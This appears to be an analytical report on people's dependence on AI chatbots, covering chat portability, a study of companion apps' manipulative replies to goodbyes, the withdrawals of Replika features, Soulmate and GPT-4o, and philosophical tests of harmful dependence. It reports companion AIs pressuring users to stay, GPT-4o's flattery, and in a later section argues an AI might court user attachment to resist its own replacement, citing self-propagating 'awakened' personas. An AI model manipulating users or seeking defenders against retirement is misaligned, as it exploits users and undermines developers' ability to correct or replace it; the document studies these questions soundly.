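A full chat history contains much more, but moving it has drawbacks. According to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*, as of spring 2026 the import tool was unavailable to people under 18, anyone with a work or school account, and anyone in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Google also uses imported chats to train its models, so someone who moves two years of conversations may give a second company their health worries and family arguments. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has built a free tool called Selective Memory that flags sensitive conversations so that users can leave them out, but it requires installing the programming language Python, which will put most people off.

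Direct transfers, in which one provider sends a user's data straight to another, were mostly still a work in progress in March 2026, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). The organization has proposed a common format for conversations, but in September it still called progress on portability "inconsistent and very incomplete".

A challenger gains from making its rivals easier to leave, but Klemperer notes that a large company may prefer its product not to work with those of other companies. The overview by Tech and Social Cohesion mentions import tools for Gemini, Claude and Meta's AI but not for ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. This fits the theory, though OpenAI does let people export their chats, which matters more than an import tool to someone who wants to leave ChatGPT.

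People have switched chatbots even without good tools for doing so. A movement called QuitChatGPT led many users to change chatbots in early 2026, and Claude reached the top of Apple's app store, according to Tom's Guide's *Google just fixed the biggest problem with leaving ChatGPT*. Anthropic and Google then offered import tools. For ordinary chatbots, changing provider doesn't seem very hard, but import tools don't help someone who wants to give up AI altogether.

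### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps can also make it harder to end a single conversation. De Freitas and co-authors studied how six such apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then write something like "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in total.

In five of the apps, 37% of the replies used at least one of six manipulative tactics. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 43%, and the newer version's discussion still describes it as "nearly half". The share falls to 31% if Flourish, an app designed for wellbeing that produced no manipulative replies, is included. Among the other five apps, it ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz.

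The researchers then tested five of the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye when told to, and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange from an invented app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

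| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in role-play | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
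| Protests that it is too soon to go | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline figure, up to 14 times more engagement, is based on the number of messages people sent after the hint. It sounds more dramatic than it is because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. The hint kept people about 80 seconds longer. Participants also hadn't decided to leave for their own reasons, so someone who needed to be elsewhere might have ignored the hint.

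In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint made people more curious (68 compared with 52 out of 100 after a long chat) but didn't change how much they enjoyed the chat, so enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The hint worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an emotional bond. The other tactics worked partly by making people angry. Angry people wrote more but didn't stay longer, probably because they sent a quick protest and left. Three-quarters of the people who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving, and many were simply being polite.

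Guilt didn't explain any of the effects either. This is weak evidence about people with a real attachment, since people feel little guilt about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago. A Replika user who has comforted the same companion for a year might react very differently to "I exist solely for you".

The manipulation can backfire on the company. People who read replies in which the AI claimed to need the user or grabbed the user's arm were much more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it. The hint kept people longest but did not significantly increase either intention, so the most effective tactic may provoke less backlash than the cruder ones.

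De Freitas and co-authors don't know whether this behaviour comes from instructions that developers wrote, from training for engagement, or from something nobody intended. If companies had tuned the replies to keep people talking, the hint would probably be the most common tactic, but it was only the fourth most common. Some of the apps also offer fictional characters, and a clingy character may just be written that way.

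### What keeping users is worth

Whether a company gains from holding people's attention depends on how it makes money. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. One that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from an extra minute and has to pay for the computing, so its income depends on whether customers renew.

Suppose 10% of an app's subscribers cancel each month, so the average subscriber stays for 10 months. If pushy goodbyes raised the rate to 12%, the average stay would fall to a little over eight months, and the company would lose a sixth of its income from each subscriber while gaining only some longer conversations. An app funded by advertising could have the same rise in cancellations and still break even if each user saw 20% more advertisements a month, and it would profit if they saw more than that.

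The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Ads Arrive in Europe, Starting With the Free Tier* (2026), from a website critical of AI, reports that OpenAI extended ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries in August, bringing the total to around 40 markets. Only users on the free and Go plans see them. The ads give OpenAI a reason to keep those users talking, but they don't show that OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to do so.

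Agents change the incentive again, because someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants it done quickly, and a company that charges a flat fee saves money if the job is short. Such a company may do better by saving people time than by holding their attention. But it still wants them to renew, and an agent with access to their email and bank card is hard to leave even if they rarely talk to it. As agents spread, companies may rely less on long conversations and more on switching costs to keep customers.

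### Useful features and deliberate obstacles

Memory and manipulative responses to goodbyes both keep people using a product, but people would miss the memory. One way to tell such features apart is to ask what users would lose if the company removed whatever makes leaving hard. If the apps stopped showing messages that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye, users would lose very little, because they didn't enjoy those messages. If a company let people export everything its AI remembered, they would keep the benefit of memory and could take it elsewhere, so the obstacle to leaving is the missing export rather than the memory itself.

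Companies sometimes create such obstacles on purpose. Klemperer's example is Gillette, which repeatedly redesigned its razors so that other manufacturers' blades wouldn't fit. Other obstacles protect users, such as making people log in again before a new agent can spend their money, which is inconvenient but helps prevent theft. Some are unplanned. A company may lack an export tool because its engineers were busy with something else, which is just as inconvenient for the user.

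The test is inconclusive for warmth, which increased both enjoyment and sadness at parting in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. A company could make its AI warmer to please users, to keep them subscribed, or both, and the product would be the same.

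## What people do when their AI is withdrawn

When a provider withdraws an AI, even users who had never thought of leaving find out how losing it affects them, which makes withdrawals a natural test of dependence. These users chose the AI themselves and may have talked to it for years, which a four-week trial can't reproduce. They also actually lose it, whereas people who name a price for a month without AI only imagine the loss. The evidence is limited because researchers have no comparison group and hear mostly from people who complain in public.

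Providers also tend to withdraw only part of what people use. The best-known cases involve a feature, a companion app and one model among several, and users could still turn to other AIs, so these cases are better evidence about attachment to a particular AI than about dependence on having one at all.

### Replika and Soulmate

In February 2023, Replika's developer removed erotic role-play from the app. Users kept their companions but found them changed, and called them "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized" (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026, *"Death" of a Chatbot*). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) describes a case study in which users treated the change as their companion's death.

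Soulmate, another companion app, shut down that autumn. Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* reports that users had only a week's warning. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, saw users discussing the closure online, got ethics approval within about a day, and collected written answers from 58 of them just before and after the shutdown. Banks told *Scientific American* that they knew the chatbot wasn't a person but said their feelings about the connection were real. According to Syracuse University's iSchool, a few were disappointed and others were deeply distraught.

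Users' responses to the closure depended on what they thought they had lost. Lai explains that people who saw their companion as portable tried to recreate it on another service, while those who saw it as inseparable from the app grieved as if for a death. Banks found her participants through a forum for Soulmate users, so people who barely noticed the closure are probably missing from her study.

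### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the standard model in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and most users lost GPT-4o without warning. Thousands protested within hours. One student told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move work such as creative projects, and had preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

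GPT-4o's users didn't get back quite what they had lost. In September, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. On 29 January 2026, the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that newer models had better personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The protest was larger than in August, but this time OpenAI didn't reverse its decision.

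Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests to a model. But Wu (2026) points out in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI has not released a fixed copy of the later version that ChatGPT users knew. OpenAI will remove the remaining versions from the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

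### What the protesters wrote

Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, which came from only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described practical dependence, such as a business that relied on GPT-4o for ideas, and 27% described an emotional bond. About 6% described both, compared with the 3.5% or so expected if the two were unrelated. People who were attached to GPT-4o may therefore have been more likely to depend on it for work, but the overlap could also be due to longer posts mentioning more topics.

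Lai also examined why private losses turned into a public campaign. Of the posts that mentioned losing the choice of model, 28% demanded rights, such as a say in OpenAI's decisions, compared with 15% of the others. Of the 31 posts that used the most coercive language, such as "forced", 16 made such demands. Posts that mentioned choice did not differ significantly from the others in expressions of grief and friendship. Lai concludes that people began to demand rights because OpenAI had taken the choice away from them, and not just because they were attached. This is plausible, but the link may partly reflect vocabulary, since complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights.

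Wu followed the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, in all languages, and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model people were trying to save, sorted the posts by the reasons they gave and the demands they made. The table shows the six most common reasons and the six most common demands. A post could contain more than one reason or demand.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts with a reason | Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
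|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and a continuing relationship | 37% | OpenAI should explain and answer for its decisions | 46% |
| Its style and the quality of its replies | 31% | Restore or keep access | 42% |
| Users' rights | 29% | Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 21% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | Give users more control | 20% |
| Wider public value | 25% | Stop stigmatizing users | 13% |
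| Personal support and shared history | 11% | Respect the rights and welfare of people or AI | 12% |

Only 1% of the posts with a demand included a request for compensation or another remedy for the loss. When Wu checked the sorting of the main reasons in a sample of 200 posts, a human coder agreed moderately to well with the majority label from five language models. Wu has not yet done the same check for the demands.

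Attachment may also be more common, or easier to express, among speakers of some languages than others. *The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese emphasis on relationships. But more than 90% of the posts came from X, and the kind of person who posts there may differ between countries.

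### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many users found the newer models cold, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that this was part of the reason for the February revolt. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested the complaint with 14 scripted conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each five times with GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, and an AI system scored all 2,100 replies.

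| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The three models did not differ significantly in empathy. The later ones were better at detecting when someone was in danger, but also more likely to give advice that should come from a professional. In a conversation with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's crisis-detection score fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

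Keeman and Keeman's conclusion that users had misdiagnosed what changed is stronger than their results support. They didn't test the full GPT-5 or GPT-5.2, which replaced GPT-4o for subscribers. The scores came from a product made by Michael Keeman's company, and no human experts checked them. They also defined empathy as recognizing and validating feelings, which leaves out humour, a familiar style and shared history. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer model made people more attached even though they found it no more helpful, so users may well have noticed a real difference that Keeman and Keeman didn't measure.

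Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's replies were more uneven, and that people remember the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more than GPT-4o's, and no comparable campaign formed around it. They answer that ordinary users rarely talked to o4-mini. That may be right, but then their test can't confirm the explanation.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the standard account of how people respond when an organization lets them down. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and therefore more likely to try voice first.

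GPT-4o's defenders were more loyal to the model than to the company. Many distrusted OpenAI, but leaving would not get GPT-4o back because no other company could offer it. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who believes this can't take Rui to Gemini, and can only try to persuade OpenAI to bring the model back. Lai thinks this explains why the posts contain many demands and few stories about moving to another service. Some people protested by cancelling their subscriptions and posting screenshots of the cancellations, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

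Lai's search would have missed most people who left, though, because someone who switched to Claude on the first day and liked it had little reason to write #keep4o afterwards. Wu's study has the same problem, so its finding that only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives can't show how many users found one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues looked at Reddit forums about AI companions and found people who had moved. One had taken a companion from ChatGPT to the service Kindroid, and another had partly recreated one on Gemini.

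Some people who said nothing publicly may have been badly hurt. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) notes that users may play down their grief because they expect others to judge them. Public posts therefore leave out people who were too embarrassed to protest, as well as those who moved on easily.

The number of people involved is also uncertain. Campaigners object to OpenAI's figure of 0.1% because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all, and subscribers had to switch back to it by hand. If, say, one user in 20 had a plan that offered it, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Even 0.1% would be 190,000 people a day, based on the estimate of 190 million daily ChatGPT users in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online essay (Lopez, 2025). By comparison, 6,270 accounts posted under the hashtag over eight months,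 and just over 30 people came to a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February.

### How long the distress lasted

None of these studies followed the same people long enough to find out when they felt better. Wu counted posts, which stayed frequent for some time after the February retirement and then gradually declined. In October 2026 the campaign was still going, and its main petition had 23,930 signatures. But people who campaign for eight months are unusual, and so a poor guide to how long most users were upset.

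Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that some people struggle to move on because they believe they can get their AI companion back. They used a language model to search 307,717 Reddit posts for ones about the end of a relationship with an AI, then read about 800 closely. People who believed this kept trying to repair the companion. One kept loading old conversations into a chatbot, watched the companion fail again each time, and called this an addiction. People who believed the loss was final tended to look back on the relationship, accept that it was over and turn to other things.

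The evidence that hope keeps people stuck is mixed. The paper's own overview lists being stuck as the usual response to a loss that people believed was permanent. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are ready to move on may find it easier to accept that a companion is gone. Still, if hope does keep people stuck, OpenAI may have prolonged some users' distress by restoring GPT-4o in August, because they learned that protest could bring it back. The API shutdown in January 2027 will partly test this. If the explanation is right, the campaign should fade faster once nobody can reach the model.

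OpenAI used feedback from GPT-4o's defenders to shape GPT-5.1, but it retired GPT-5.1 too, on 11 March 2026, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anyone who had settled for that model in February had to adjust again within a month.

### When attachment protects a model

In August 2025, users' protests led a company to reverse its decision to withdraw an AI model. This matters for safety because companies sometimes change or remove a model to protect people. Naito argues that attachment makes such changes harder, both politically and commercially, and that the best time to make them is therefore before people become attached.

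GPT-4o shows how keeping a model available can put users at risk. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update because it flattered users, and families began suing the company in August 2025. In November, seven more lawsuits accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions. Wu notes that OpenAI listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Yet subscribers could use the older model for another six months. If Keeman and Keeman's scores are right, it was also worse at noticing when they were in danger.

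When OpenAI began moving sensitive conversations to other models as a safety measure, some users started a petition against it. In Wu's study, 21% of the posts that made a demand objected to interference with the model's behaviour, a category that includes this switching and other safety mechanisms. Not all of these users were against safety. Many objected that the replacement was worse, or that OpenAI had switched models without asking them.

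Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement but didn't prevent it. By February 2026, OpenAI had given about two weeks' notice, adjusted the personality of its newer models and could cite low use. With only two removals of one model to compare, we can't tell which of these allowed the second to last. Other companies have kept to their original decisions. Character.AI banned under-18s from open-ended chat after a 14-year-old user's suicide, and kept the ban although several users described it as "absolute hell".

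A law can also require a company to withdraw an AI companion. Sixth Tone reports that Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July ban services that "induce emotional dependence". Alibaba removed the companion features from its chatbot Qwen that day. ByteDance gave Doubao users three months to move their characters to a sister app before it deleted the characters. Users who want these companions back would have to persuade the government as well as the company.

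People are still campaigning to save parts of ChatGPT. The petition *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI not to retire an older voice feature on 11 December. Its opening appeal says that people depend on the feature for work, education and accessibility, and doesn't mention love or grief. People can protest in this way without being emotionally attached to what is being withdrawn.

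### How a model could gain defenders by accident

Users' protests can keep a model in service longer even if the model does nothing to encourage them. Suppose a company alternates between warm models and plain ones and plans to keep each for 12 months. If users protest whenever a warm model is about to be withdrawn, and the company responds by keeping it for six more months, warm models will be in service 60% of the time instead of 50%.

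This is a simple form of natural selection. For the effect to grow over time, the models that survive must also pass on their traits, which a company can make happen. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got improved personalities and settings for warmth. OpenAI retired GPT-4o but tried to give later models some of what people had liked about it. Training on users' approval has a similar effect, because it rewards whatever makes people like a model.

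People liked GPT-4o's style, some became attached to the model, and they objected when OpenAI took it away. This explains everything known about the protests without assuming that GPT-4o wanted anything.

### Whether an AI might seek defenders

More worryingly, an AI system might make people fond of it so that they will protect it. A common idea in AI safety is that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being replaced, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. A chatbot has few ways to prevent its developer from replacing it, but it talks to millions of people. If it could make some of them love it and convince them that its retirement would be a death, they might fight to keep it. The August protest showed that this can work, and later models can learn about the protest from their training text.

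Any of these steps could fail. The system may not have a goal that lasts from one conversation to the next. It may not know that its developer plans to replace it, or may not care. Even if it cares, it may not be able to start a protest by talking to people one at a time.

The cases Lopez collected come closest to the behaviour this argument predicts. Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts, perhaps thousands, whose owners believed they had "awakened" a conscious personality in an AI, usually GPT-4o. Most of these cases began in or after April 2025. The users then campaigned for AI rights and posted manifestos that the AI had written. They also shared "seeds", prompts that bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots, and "spores", records that let a particular personality continue in another model. Some said openly that they wanted their texts to end up in the training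 data of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, about half of them worked.

Lopez at first thought GPT-4o was lucky that its users campaigned for it, and later became less sure. But Lopez thinks it most likely that these chatbot personalities spread mainly without a plan, as parasites do, and that most are not malicious. Lopez's essay doesn't measure how common they are and has no comparison group. Many of the users had asked for an awakened AI, so the chatbot may just have given them the story they wanted.

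One commenter objected that Lopez had left out what the users believe, and compared the essay to an account of Christianity that never mentions what Christians believe. The commenter argued that if users think a conscious being needs help, it makes sense for them to spread its messages, and that "misguided altruism" describes this better than parasitism. Lopez replied that people can be sincere and still come to harm, and that the AI often gives them an inflated sense of their own importance.

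*Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up essay, argues that the parasite is the pattern of text that gets copied, and that the AI's personality is only a symptom. A personality could therefore be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms people. The essay predicts that personalities that get their users to post everywhere will do more harm than those in long private relationships, because a private companion lasts only while its user can keep talking to it. It also predicts that clearly different types will have developed by late 2026, and says that their still looking alike would be evidence against strong selection. Someone could now test this by repeating Lopez's search.

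Even if these predictions came true, they would support the selection explanation rather than the strategy one. An attached user, a petition or a chatbot's plea not to be shut down fits both explanations. OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, so its moving words about being retired are weak evidence that it wanted to survive.

An experiment could separate the explanations better. Researchers could have some copies of a model read, during other work, that its developer will soon replace it, and have other copies read the same about a different model. Both groups would then talk to people who never mention replacement. If only the copies that read about their own replacement became warmer, brought up their retirement or encouraged people to object, that would be evidence of strategy, especially if they concentrated on people with influence. The researchers would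 also have to rule out imitation, since training text contains many stories about machines that beg for their lives. Williams and colleagues have already shown that a model can learn to single out susceptible users when training rewards it, though the reward in their experiment was approval rather than survival.

### What the users say they were defending

GPT-4o's defenders say they were protecting something good, and would reject the suggestion that the model was using them. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others wrote that it had calmed them or helped them through depression. Autistic users relied on it to sort out their feelings and put them into words, according to a Forbes report that 量子位 describes. Such people can know that GPT-4o is software and still be worse off without it. In Wu's study, 13% of the posts that made a demand objected to stigma, such as portrayals of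 users as addicted or deluded.

They also have an argument about fairness. Subscribers had paid for a service that let them choose a model, and many had spent months learning how to work with GPT-4o. If OpenAI's newer models were better on average but worse for these subscribers, the average improvement didn't address their complaint. This argument doesn't depend on whether GPT-4o was conscious or whether users' attachment to it was healthy.

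The campaigners have asked for less over time. At first they wanted GPT-4o back in ChatGPT. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others could run it. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and acting autonomously. Another campaigner argued that OpenAI can't call the model obsolete and also treat it as too valuable to release.

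Those ratings don't cover the risks in the lawsuits, such as emotional manipulation. If OpenAI released the weights, it also couldn't withdraw the model or correct every copy after the model harmed someone. The coalition's fallback request, a promise not to delete the weights, avoids this problem, but it wouldn't let anyone talk to GPT-4o again.

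## When unwillingness to leave is a harm

A person with type 1 diabetes would die without insulin, but nobody thinks they are worse off for refusing to give it up. People also depend on glasses, on being able to read and on one another, and someone who managed without all of these would usually have a worse life. So the fact that the translator would lose more and more by leaving her AI doesn't show by itself that it has harmed her.

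If her dependence is a harm, it must be for some other reason, such as how she came to want the AI or who controls it. Philosophers have proposed several tests, most of them long before chatbots existed, and each has counterexamples.

### Preferences that shrink to fit

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Elster uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. The fox doesn't want the grapes, so these utilitarians must conclude that he loses nothing by going without them. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, one that people form by adjusting their hopes to what is possible. He adds in the preface that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them.

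A translator who loses the ability to draft from a blank page, and then decides that drafting was always drudgery, resembles the fox in the fable who calls the grapes sour because he can't reach them. But she might be right, since she drafted for years, whereas the fox never tasted the grapes. One test would be whether she still called drafting drudgery once she could do it well again.

Changing one's preferences to fit one's options is often sensible. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has done this, and few people would call it a mistake. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences that other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. So the adjustment alone doesn't show that anything is wrong.

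Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, relies less on how a preference arose. She lists central capabilities that everyone should have, including many that women have often not wanted for themselves, and holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for policy. To limit the paternalism in this, she aims for people to have these capabilities, whether or not they use them. For example, a woman should be able to take part in politics, but nobody should force her to.

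This distinction works less well for skills. People can keep a right to vote for decades without voting, but a translator who never drafts may lose the ability to draft. Someone might have to make her practise to protect her capability, which is the kind of pressure Nussbaum wants to avoid. People can also disagree about which skills belong on such a list. Reading surely does, but drafting contracts probably doesn't.

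### Approving of one's own desires

In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compared three drug addicts, each with an irresistible desire for the drug. The unwilling addict wishes that this desire didn't move him. The willing addict is glad that it does and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online summary, would do whatever was necessary to get the desire back if it lost its force. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. The young adult who wanted to use a chatbot but wished they wanted it less resembles the unwilling addict, though their desire was probably not irresistible.

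The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts freely when he takes the drug, and is morally responsible for it, but lacks free will because it is only a coincidence that he wants to have the desire he acts on. He would take the drug even if he no longer wanted to have that desire. A contented AI user could be in the same position, unable to leave as well as unwilling, and not know it, because people who never try to stop don't find out whether they could.

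A more serious problem for this test is that whatever produced a desire can also produce the person's approval of it. Claude users who had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated those conversations above average. If their approval were enough, nothing would be wrong with their reliance on Claude.

### Where a desire came from

John Christman's solution is to look at the desire's history. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's three conditions from 1991 for being autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person didn't resist the desire's development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, their lack of resistance wasn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, that reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

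In a later chapter, *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman asks whether the person would disown the desire if they learned how it arose. He imagines a woman who is devoted to a revolutionary cause only because someone kidnapped and tortured her, which she has forgotten. If she would reject her devotion on learning this, it isn't autonomous. Disliking the process isn't enough, since people can think their upbringing was too strict and still accept how they turned out. An autonomous person must also be able to change the traits they reject.

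The two versions can lead to different conclusions about AI. Suppose the translator would have cut back if she had noticed her growing reliance on her AI, but is content with it now that she fully understands how it developed. She fails the 1991 test because she would have resisted, and passes the later one because she doesn't disown the desire.

Christman discusses two objections to relying on reflection at all. In the first, a woman tells her long-term partner at breakfast that she has been reconsidering the relationship. Even if she has decided she is more committed than ever, the conversation may shake them both. The second comes from Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure*. Jude loves his cousin Sue, but he is married and had a strict Christian upbringing, so when he reflects on his feelings, he mistakes them for a friend's concern and disowns the desire that is most truly his. Someone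 attached to an AI companion could make the same mistake. If everyone around them thinks such attachments are pathetic, they may reject the feeling out of shame, even though nobody manipulated them into it.

Reflection also fails if the AI has influenced it. Christman excludes reflection distorted by factors that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs, torture or an education that leaves little room for questions. A year of flattering replies may make a person more likely to judge the AI favourably without guaranteeing it, so it is unclear whether he would exclude that person's reflection too.

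### Living at someone else's mercy

A person can pass all these tests and still depend on someone who could ruin them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea of freedom as legally protected choice, regardless of what others want, to Roman thinkers. A slave lacks this freedom no matter how much latitude the master allows. In an interview for Prospect's *Just freedom*, Pettit said that people under another person's power are unfree even if that person is "really nice". He calls freedom from such power non-domination. Domination, like power in Emerson's theory, is a potential that need not be used, so an AI provider can dominate users it has always treated well.

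The obvious difficulty is that almost everyone is exposed to somebody's power. Three strong neighbours could overpower most people, but it seems wrong to conclude that nobody with neighbours is free. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree and gives weight to legal protection, which helps with this case because the neighbours would be imprisoned for attacking someone. He also acknowledges that the philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role of non-domination in deciding what the law and the state ought to do.

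An AI user also differs from a slave because a master can punish a slave who leaves, while a provider can normally only change or withdraw its service. As in Emerson's theory, that power matters less if the user has a substitute. Dependence on spectacles seems harmless because many opticians can make the same pair, and none of them can take it back. The supply of insulin is less secure, and a diabetic with only one possible supplier would have good reason to worry about that supplier's power, but no reason to stop taking insulin.

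### Dependence that makes a person more independent

Some critics object to the ideal of autonomy because it seems to favour people who need nobody. Most philosophers of autonomy answer that relationships and self-determination needn't conflict, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Relational accounts go further and treat other people as part of what makes autonomy possible. According to *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, the contributors to Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* tried to protect personal choice while recognizing that bodies, society and history shape everyone.

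Disability scholars and activists have made a related argument from experience. In the independent living movement, independence means being in charge of the help one receives, not doing without it. Suppose a woman can dress herself in two hours each morning, or in 15 minutes with an assistant. If she hires the assistant, she depends on someone else but has more of the day for her own plans. It would be wrong to say she had lost autonomy. But she would have lost some if an agency decided when she got up, or if she couldn't dismiss an assistant who bullied her.

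By this standard, an autistic person who uses an AI to put feelings into words may be more autonomous with it than without it. That depends on whether the AI helps them live as they choose and lets them control how it helps.

The standard hard case for relational accounts is the deferential housewife, who puts her husband's wishes before her own and is sincerely proud of it. On procedural accounts, autonomy depends only on how she formed her values, so she may count as autonomous. Substantive accounts also require certain attitudes or social conditions, such as self-respect or a real chance to live differently, and she may lack these. But a philosopher who denies her autonomy on these grounds has to tell a thoughtful woman that her choice isn't really hers. A user who calmly prefers to let an AI make most of their decisions would raise the same problem.

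### Addiction as a plan

Some economists doubt that a dependence is objectionable at all if the person saw it coming. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that people choose them as part of a consistent plan for their whole lives. In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment is

u(y, c, S)

where c is current use of the addictive good, y is everything else they consume, and S is a stock built up by past use. In the simplest version, the stock changes at the rate

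dS/dt = c − δS

so use adds to it, and it fades at the speed δ. Someone who talks to an AI for five hours a week, with a tenth of the stock fading weekly, would end up with a stock of 50.

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if using more now leads them to use more later. For that to happen, past use must make present use more valuable. This isn't enough on its own, because a far-sighted person also considers what a bigger stock will do to them. In the simplest case, addiction requires

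(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

Here α_cs is how much past use raises the value of a little more use now, −α_ss is how quickly the stock's effect on the person's life worsens as the stock grows, and σ is the person's impatience. Suppose α_cs is 1, −α_ss is 0.6 and δ is 0.2. For a patient person with σ = 0.1, the left side is 0.5, which is below 0.6, so they aren't potentially addicted. A less patient person with σ = 0.3 is potentially addicted, because the left side rises to 0.7.

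The definition also covers good habits. Becker and Murphy count jogging and religion as beneficial addictions, and say that people can become addicted to music, work and other people. They accept that many addicts are unhappy, but think unhappiness often causes the addiction, and that these addicts would be even unhappier if someone stopped them. They compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, the smokers will quit and the single people will marry once they find a way to make the long-term benefit exceed the short-term loss.

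If this is right, the translator's growing difficulty in leaving is just a drawback she accepted in exchange for something better. But Becker and Murphy use a very weak sense of "rational". They allow people to discount the future as heavily as they like, so someone who ignores next year completely still qualifies, even though they will have little reason to be glad of their plan when next year comes.

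### Paying people to put down their phones

In the theory, past use makes present use more valuable, so someone who knows that a habit will soon become more expensive should start cutting back now. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) tested this prediction on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones in the spring and summer of 2020. An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

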